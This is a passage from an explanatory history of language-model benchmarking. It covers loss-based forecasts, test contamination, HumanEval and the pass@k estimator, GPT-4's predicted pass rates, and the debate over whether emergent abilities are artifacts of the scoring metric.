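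Loss on held-out text is an attractive predictor of task scores because it doesn't depend on how a task is worded. Across GPT-2 and its smaller versions, LAMBADA scores rose at a nearly constant rate as Penn Treebank loss fell. Extending that trend to GPT-3, which had a Penn Treebank perplexity of 20.5, gives a LAMBADA score of about 78%, very close to its zero-shot score of 76.2% but well below its few-shot score. The comparison is rough, since the GPT-2 scores depend on a rule barring function words as answers, but it suggests that anyone predicting a score from loss has to specify the prompt as well as the test.

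Task scores could also make it look as if scaling had stopped helping when it had not. Before GPT-3, critics argued that adding hardware and data was not the way forward, pointing out that doubling model size had improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5%. GPT-3 then beat the previous LAMBADA record by 8 points zero-shot and by 18 points with the new prompt.

### Test questions in the training data

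GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public web, which includes many of the tests. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug in their filter left some in, and they could not afford to retrain the model. They disclosed the bug and tried to measure how much the remaining overlap affected the scores. For each test, they made a clean version that left out any example sharing a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared the model's scores on the clean and full versions.

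On a quarter of the tests, the filter flagged more than half of the examples, yet most scores barely changed when the flagged examples were removed. LAMBADA had substantial real leakage, but the score on its clean examples was within 0.5% of the score on the full set. The filter flagged over 90% of the examples in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every case that Brown and colleagues checked by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. They also pointed out that if the clean examples happen to be easier, the comparison could hide an effect of memorization.

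Leakage did more harm to the public tests of loss than to reading tests, because a loss test scores the model on predicting the passage itself, while a reading test uses the passage only as background. Four Wikipedia-based loss tests and one built from children's books were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues dropped them and made the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern web, their main language-modelling test.

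### What larger models gained at Gopher's scale

DeepMind made a broader comparison with the Gopher family, six models of 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues tested them on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning.

They chose tasks on which a model could be scored from the probabilities it gave to fixed text, and did not use F1. Twenty were language-modelling tasks, measured in bits per byte, and the other 132 were multiple-choice. This let them score all the models with one simple procedure, but it did not measure any ability that shows only when a model has to write its own answer.

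Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the 124 tasks with a published result to compare. That percentage depends heavily on how the tests were divided into tasks. The exam MMLU counts as 57 tasks, one per subject, and BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, counts as 62. Together they make up more than three-quarters of the 152 tasks in the full evaluation. The breakdown by kind of task is more useful, because it shows that a developer who cared about mathematics had less reason to pay for a larger model than one who cared about fact-checking.

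### Finnveden's extrapolation

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) estimated what would happen if the trends in the GPT-3 paper continued. Plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefit of growth, because the small models were unusually good for their size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe.

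Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead, in four steps:

1. Put each score on a common scale: (score − chance) / (maximum − chance). The maximum was set about 5% above human performance where a human score existed. On Winogrande, a two-option test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 77.7% and humans 94%, so GPT-3 had covered about 57% of the distance from guessing to the maximum.
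2. Average the tests within each of 11 categories, then give each category equal weight. Otherwise the ten arithmetic tests, with their sudden rise, would have bent the overall curve upward.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-curve to the scores as functions of the logarithm of the loss.
4. Use Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to estimate the compute needed to reach each level of loss.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden was comfortable with this as an approximation across many tests. The choice of curve was harder to justify because none of the averages had clearly begun to level off, so the data could not show where an S-curve would bend. Finnveden thought the straight lines were too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves were more likely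 to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. They would become more likely than not after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Finnveden expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring that cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Even then, the system would probably not automate most human work, since the tests did not measure long-term planning or new scientific ideas.

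In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, which allowed the first check of the trend. Finnveden added these results to the graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). The average score was on the trend, and scores on reading and common-sense tests were on their own trends. Scores on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, were above trend, while those on general-knowledge questions, pronoun tests and sentence completion were below.

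PaLM's result supports the forecast only weakly. By the 6ND rule, PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, less than one of the five or six orders of magnitude at issue. Google also claimed to have improved its methods since GPT-3, so Finnveden counted PaLM's on-trend result as slightly below trend. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, which Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown to be a poor guide to the best use of compute. If the inferred loss was wrong, a second error, in the link between loss and scores, could have offset the first and made the graph look just as good.

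A broader test a year later supported the general approach. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-bench followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

### Why F1 lost ground

F1 worked tolerably well for systems that copied a short phrase out of a passage, but it is a poor measure of answers in a model's own words. If the reference answer is "it was safe", the answer "it was not safe" gets an F1 of 86 because three of its four words match, while "no danger at all" gets zero. Extra words also lower the score, as they did for "Eiffel Tower in Paris". When developers taught models to reply in whole sentences, F1 could therefore fall even as the answers got better.

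Part of GPT-3's deficit on the reading tests may come from the tests' answer conventions. Brown and colleagues noted that its results varied widely across tests with different answer formats. On QuAC, where the model must select part of the passage and follow the conventions of a staged dialogue, GPT-3 scored 13 points below an early baseline system. Finnveden suspected that fine-tuned systems had an advantage because they could learn which part of a text the test-makers tended to pick and where to begin and end the excerpt. That skill raises F1 without requiring a better understanding of the passage.

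Scores on the reading tests also had little room left to rise. Fine-tuned systems had already reached 90.7 on CoQA, above the human score of 89, and GPT-3 was within four points of humans without any training on the task. A further tenfold increase in scale could have added only a few points. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published scores on only four of the more than 20 tests in Finnveden's extrapolation.

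Finnveden had by then recommended harder tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, because tests that models have nearly solved provide little information. MMLU also avoids having to judge wording, because it is multiple-choice. However, this means a model only has to recognize a correct answer, which is easier than producing one.

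## Code that must pass tests, 2021 to 2023

Coding tasks avoided the weaknesses of both F1 and multiple-choice exams, because a model can write a program from scratch and a tester can then run it to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made this a standard measure by introducing HumanEval, a benchmark that developers used to compare coding models for the next few years. The paper also introduced Codex, a series of OpenAI models trained to write code.

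### Judging code by running it

Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, using either exact match or BLEU, the word-overlap score for translations. If the reference is "return a + b", the answer "return a - b" differs by one character but is wrong, while "return sum([a, b])" shares little of the text but is right. Adding more references doesn't help much, because any problem has a vast number of correct solutions. Loss has a similar weakness, since it depends on the probability a model assigns to one particular text.

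Chen and colleagues instead measured functional correctness. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of its unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Their main argument for this measure was that human developers already judge code this way.

The Codex paper computed BLEU scores for programs written by its largest model and compared those that passed the tests with those that failed. The scores overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than working ones. The paper shows this overlap for only four randomly chosen problems, but that is enough to make a rise in BLEU poor evidence that a model writes more working code.

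One HumanEval problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime. In one attempt, Codex wrote a function that checked divisors correctly but called 1 a prime, so the attempt failed. But partial credit would reward a function that always answers "false", which satisfies three of the seven examples in the problem's description. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS", which introduced an earlier and harder set of problems, reported the average share of tests passed as well as the share of programs that passed them all, because so few did. Chen and colleagues counted only programs that passed every test.

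Automatic tests also made large experiments practical. Chen and colleagues ran 200 programs per problem to score Codex. When they trained a model for the reverse task, describing what a piece of code does, they could not score the descriptions automatically, so they graded only 10 per problem by hand.

### HumanEval and the Codex results

HumanEval has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, often with examples, and the model must write the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem then check the result. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which had solutions to many existing programming problems. They ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code could do no damage.

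They made Codex by training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens, drawn from 159 gigabytes of Python. The loss on held-out code followed a power law in the number of parameters N, as Kaplan and colleagues had found for ordinary text:

L(N) = (N / 5.92 × 10⁷)^−0.13.

The loss column below gives the value of this formula at each nominal model size. The other columns give the measured pass rates with 1, 10 and 100 attempts per problem.

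| Parameters | Loss (nats per token) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.23 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 0.73 | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Pass rates rose smoothly with size, but size mattered less than training data. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no extra training on code solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text included some code, did about as well as the Codex model with 300 million. Chen and colleagues then trained Codex further on standalone functions that passed their tests. These functions resemble HumanEval problems more closely than most code on GitHub does. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved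 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 28.8% for Codex at the same size.

Better prediction of code could work against writing correct code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. This gap widened as the models grew. Next-token training encourages this behavior because buggy code is more likely to be followed by more buggy code.

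### Estimating pass@k

In 2019, Kulal and colleagues measured pass@k by generating k programs per problem and counting the problems for which at least one passed, but the result depended heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by generating a larger number n of programs per problem, counting the number c that passed, and calculating how often a random choice of k from those n would include a success.

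There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is its average over all problems. If fewer than k programs failed, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of 5 programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those sets contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

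A shortcut is to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832 from the observed success rate of 0.3. This treats the five attempts as draws with replacement, so the same failed program can be drawn more than once. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut gives values that are too low on average, even when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using the shortcut could raise its reported score just by generating more programs.

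Their own formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value for any n of at least k. To see why, let p be the probability that a single program passes. The true pass@k is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, and c follows a binomial distribution. The expected share of all-failure choices is

Σᵢ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n−i),

where i runs from 0 to n − k. The product C(n, i) × C(n−i, k) equals C(n, k) × C(n−k, i), because both count the ways to pick i successes and k failures from n programs. Substituting this and taking out a factor of (1 − p)^k leaves

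(1 − p)^k × Σᵢ C(n−k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n−k−i).

The remaining sum adds all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, so it equals 1. The expected share of all-failure choices is therefore (1 − p)^k, as required.

### The number of attempts is part of the measure

Two pass rates can be compared only if they use the same k. The Codex model with 300 million parameters scored 36.3% with 100 attempts per problem, while a model 40 times its size scored 28.8% with one.

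The choice of k also changes the shape of a scaling curve. Going from 679 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.11 nats, and so does going from 2.5 billion to 12 billion. The first step raises pass@1 by 5.1 points and the second by 7.5, so progress appears to speed up. The same steps raise pass@100 by 18.6 and then 12.8 points, so by that measure progress appears to slow down.

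An overall pass@1 does not determine pass@k, because pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread across problems. If a model has a 30% chance on each of two problems, its pass@5 is 83%. If it has a 60% chance on one and no chance on the other, its pass@1 is still 30%, but its pass@5 is only 49%. Codex's chances varied widely between problems. On three examples in the paper, the largest model's chance of success in one attempt was 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

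The best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and a higher temperature makes its attempts more varied. For the 679-million-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. Variety helps with 100 attempts because only one has to succeed.

Pass@100 also assumes that someone can identify the working program among the 100. Codex-S wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but finding it required running the tests. A programmer who uses the model for autocompletion usually has no tests to run. When Chen and colleagues picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the success rate was 44.5%. That was still better than a single attempt. Repeated sampling later became one of the main ways to use test-time compute.

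Some users need a model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test outside programming, scored 18 models on single and repeated attempts. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in one attempt and 97% to 98% in at least one of four attempts. Small differences in single-attempt scores became large gaps when every attempt had to be right.

### Predicting GPT-4's pass rates

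Two years after Codex, OpenAI used HumanEval to forecast what a model would be able to do before it had finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was for loss, on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. Using the same methods as for GPT-4, OpenAI trained smaller models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute and fitted the curve

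L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to its full compute, and the prediction proved highly accurate.

The second forecast was for HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that the average negative log pass rate approximately followed a power law:

−mean(ln pass rate) = α × C^−β,

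where α and β are positive constants and the mean is over a set of problems. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 at a thousandth of the final compute, and each tenfold increase cuts it by 20%. Three such increases bring it down to 1.02. If all the problems were equally hard, the pass rate would have risen from 14% to 36%.

Like loss, this measure averages negative log-probabilities, here the probabilities that the model writes a program that passes. It therefore reflects progress that barely changes an ordinary pass rate. When a model's chance of solving a hard problem doubles from 1% to 2%, the negative log falls by 0.69, but the pass rate rises by only one percentage point.

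The logarithm also limited which problems OpenAI could use. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, and very low rates are hard to estimate. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts will produce no success about 90% of the time. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them.

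OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but it covered only tasks that far smaller models could already do occasionally. The method has no data for tasks that no smaller model has ever completed, which are the ones someone worried about a dangerous new ability would most want to forecast. Outsiders also couldn't reuse the curve, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's compute and its graphs showed other models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

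A forecast of the mean log pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate, which is the score developers usually publish. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5% and its mean negative log pass rate is 2.36. If it passes both 45.5% of the time, the average is the same but the mean negative log pass rate is 0.79. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole of HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and the GPT-4 report contains no advance prediction of GPT-4's score.

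OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes got worse with scale, and that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

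### Later tests of the power law

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on Pythia, a public series of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems and took the logarithm of the average pass rate, where OpenAI had averaged the logarithms. They also added a floor, E₀:

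−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α.

All three constants depended on k. For one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that the pass rate would never exceed about 14%, however much compute went into training. For 100 attempts, E₀ was almost zero. The exponent α rose from 0.121 for one attempt to 0.375 for 10,000. It's hard to believe that 14% is a real limit for language models on school mathematics, so E₀ is better read as a description of how these particular models improved.

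Schaeffer and colleagues used models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the one trained with the most. Their forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts became reliable only once the fit included models with about a hundredth of that model's compute. OpenAI had extrapolated ten times further. OpenAI's choice of problems and its control over how it trained every model in the series may have helped.

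Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went back to HumanEval at Apple. They fitted −ln(pass@1) = A / C^α to their smaller training runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. They also put compute and attempts into one formula:

ln(−ln pass@k) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C × ln k.

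The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. In Krajewski and colleagues' data, larger runs gained more from extra attempts, measured on this scale. The curves apply only to one mix of training data. When the team trained on general web text without the added code and mathematics, the models did no better than chance on the coding tests.

### Why HumanEval stopped separating models

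The best single model in *The Capability Frontier* (2026) scored 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. It left about four of the 164 problems unsolved. Two models that score 97% and 95% differ by three problems, and the standard error of a score near 97% is about 1.3 points, so another set of similar problems could easily reverse their order. Akhtar and colleagues cite HumanEval as a benchmark that saturated rapidly.

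The tests were also too weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which checks solutions to the same problems much more thoroughly. It adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The stricter tests cut pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. A larger drop at 100 attempts makes sense because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If 1% of a model's programs for a problem are wrong but pass, there is a 63% chance that 100 attempts will include at least one of them.

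Writing the problems by hand protected HumanEval from leakage only at first, because Chen and colleagues then published them on GitHub, the source of Codex's training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training data and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. Problems can also leak through synthetic training data, or when developers use a test to choose between versions of a model. The review treats even HumanEval+ as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

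HumanEval remains useful for weaker models, whose scores still have room to rise. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models on it with one attempt and with eight attempts per problem. Several models wrote otherwise working code that contained stray characters Python could not read, so the evaluators removed these before running the tests. Otherwise, formatting errors would have lowered the pass rates.

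A near-perfect score on short functions leaves much of programming untested. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) found in *Vibe Coding* that early coding benchmarks were saturated, but models that reliably generated code were still weak at detecting faults. Longer functions were already a problem in 2021, when Chen and colleagues asked Codex to chain simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then deleting every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can chain two such operations can usually chain many. Developers later turned to tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model must resolve reported problems in real software projects.

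## The dispute over sudden jumps in ability, 2022 to 2024

The smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but the largest scored much higher. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay near chance up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They also warned that risks might emerge in the same way, which is why the dispute that followed drew in people with little interest in benchmarks.

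### Flat lines that turned upward

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

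GPT-3 failed WiC, a test of word meaning, at every size. Because larger versions did no better, Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design was the problem and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Greater scale proved to be enough when Google's PaLM, which kept the one-directional design, rose well above chance as it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They found 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because they were too noisy. No kind of task stood out as especially prone to jumps, and fewer arithmetic tasks were emergent than they expected.

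The critical scales, at which abilities seemed to jump, are rough estimates. In the Gopher series, the largest model had 280 billion parameters and the next largest had 7.1 billion, so a steady rise between those two sizes would look like a jump. Size was also not the only factor. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

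Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a score requiring an exact match could make many small improvements look like one large one. They measured the loss on six of the emergent tasks and found that it fell steadily even among small models whose scores were low and flat. But they didn't think scoring was the whole explanation. On three tasks where models wrote their own answers, scores that gave partial credit jumped at the same scale as exact-match scores, and they could not predict from the falling loss where the jump would come.

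### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a mathematical argument. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. Then p, the probability the model gives to the correct token, rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). If an answer has T tokens, the scorer accepts it only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, then

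P(whole answer right) = p^T = e^(−T × loss).

Counting wrong tokens instead gives an average of T × (1 − p). The table compares the two measures for a ten-token answer.

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
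| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors and adds about 80 points.

The same thing happens along a scaling curve. Suppose the loss per token is 0.8 nats for the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Five successive models then get 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61% of ten-token answers completely right. The loss follows an exact power law throughout, with no sudden change at any model size.

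Small test sets make the jump look sharper. On a 100-question test, the first of these five models would score zero about 97% of the time and the second about 16% of the time, so a model with a little ability can appear to have none. Schaeffer and colleagues added a third cause, that researchers had tested too few large models to see the shape of the rise.

They acknowledged that errors are not independent. If a model gets 80% of tokens right but all its errors fall in the same fifth of the answers, it gets 80% of ten-token answers right, far more than the 11% in the table. The formula explains why the curve bends, but a forecaster who used it to predict an actual score could be badly wrong.

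Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model only has to pick one option. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this by defining the reported score as the probability that some continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. If an athlete's jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, increasing the average from 90 to 110 centimetres raises the success rate from 2% to 98%.

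### Rescoring arithmetic, BIG-bench and image models

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement looked smooth.

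They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^T implies. This is better evidence than the smooth edit-distance curve, which had only four points, none of them between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Codex's pass rate had fallen similarly with each operation added to a chain.

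Next they surveyed BIG-bench. They reasoned that if jumps came from the models, a task that showed a jump should show it under any reasonable measure. They scored each curve by dividing the total change in performance by a typical step between neighbouring models, calculated as the square root of the median squared step. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50 score 50 on this index, while an even climb from 0 to 50 over five models scores 4. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures showed signs of emergence. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei had labelled emergent tasks by hand, and over 92% of the labelled BIG-bench cases used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

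The 92% is hard to interpret by itself, because a measure used for most tasks would account for most jumps even if the choice of measure made no difference. Rescoring the same tasks with a different measure is a fairer test. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

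In their last test, they chose scoring methods that created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but their ability seemed to jump when the score required several characters in a row to be right.

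These experiments show that the choice of measure can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump on record. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) noted, and its title became more widely known than these caveats.

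### When only the whole answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor test of whether the model can add. Edit distance has this problem. The sum of 5,231 and 2,140 is 7,371, and edit distance scores the answers 7,372 and 1,371 the same because each has one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 6,000.

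Windows on Theory also argues that many useful reasoning tasks require a long series of steps, where one mistake can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, the sharp curve describes how useful the model is, because the components described by the smooth curve are not useful on their own. It may also be impossible to identify those components before someone has solved the task, which would leave forecasters with no smooth quantity to extrapolate.

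Wei also disputed that a smoother measure always exists. On a task that required transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a large kink, whereas the p^T argument depends on the loss falling smoothly. The power laws of Kaplan and colleagues describe the average loss over a large body of text, and any one task contributes so little to that average that its own loss could fall suddenly without a visible effect on it. Wei's other examples were tasks on which scores fell over several model sizes before rising, which rescaling the vertical axis cannot turn into a steady rise.

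Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted when exact-match scores would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could do this. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's log pass rates comes closest to such evidence, though it covered only problems that much smaller models had already solved at least once.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps by plotting scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens of training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, as Finnveden had assumed in 2020.

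On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues attributed the difference to these four being harder. One of the eight datasets, a reading test called RACE, uses almost the same multiple-choice format as MMLU but gives the model the passage that contains the answer.

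They then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose below it, just as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argued that this early improvement was not a gain in ability. For one question, the Brier score is

Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²,

where ŷⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. When the right answer is equally likely to be any of four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 gets 0.75. The score has halved, yet neither model has used anything in the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model knows something, and the models crossed that line at the same loss as before.

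Du and colleagues made the same objection to the LaMDA result. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model had a better Brier score than uniform guessing would get on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. This relies on their guess that the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options. If the guess is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident when they did not know the answer.

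A falling loss on the correct option can mislead in a similar way, because the wrong options may also be becoming more probable. Wei and colleagues had seen this on three multiple-choice tasks, where the curves for right and wrong options moved together and separated only around the scale where accuracy rose.

The result is solid evidence against the view that continuous measures always remove the threshold, but it supports only part of the original claim. Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, not suddenly, once the loss fell below 2.2. They also checked continuous measures only on the two exams. They scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so the p^T argument could still explain the flat stretch in those scores.

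Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If the threshold is η and loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the irreducible loss and N₀ and α are constants, then the ability appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This converts a loss threshold into a size threshold, so both can describe the same event. But the size is very sensitive to η. With the constants from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no irreducible term, a threshold of 2.2 nats corresponds to 2.7 billion parameters and one of 2.1 nats to 5.1 billion. These sizes are only illustrative, since loss values from different tokenizers and training texts are not comparable.

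An ability that needs a billion parameters in ordinary English may need far fewer in simpler language. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text limited almost entirely to about 21,000 words found in speech to children. On eight tasks filtered to the same vocabulary, a model with 165 million parameters averaged 64%, against 62% for a model six times larger trained on ordinary English. On the unfiltered tasks, the smaller model averaged 56% and the larger one 61%.

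### Whether anyone can see a jump coming

Both sides accept that the shape of a scaling curve depends on the measure, a point Wei and colleagues made in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures.

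Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use the word both for sudden rises in accuracy and for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes the abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. That would explain where an ability comes from, but a score could still rise suddenly as those three factors improve.

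The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to let a model file invoices needs the share of invoices that are entirely right. A forecaster wants a smooth measure that changes even among small models, because a score of zero doesn't show how close they are to success. The forecaster must still convert that measure into the share of correct invoices, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not attempt that conversion in their experiments for any model they had not yet tested.

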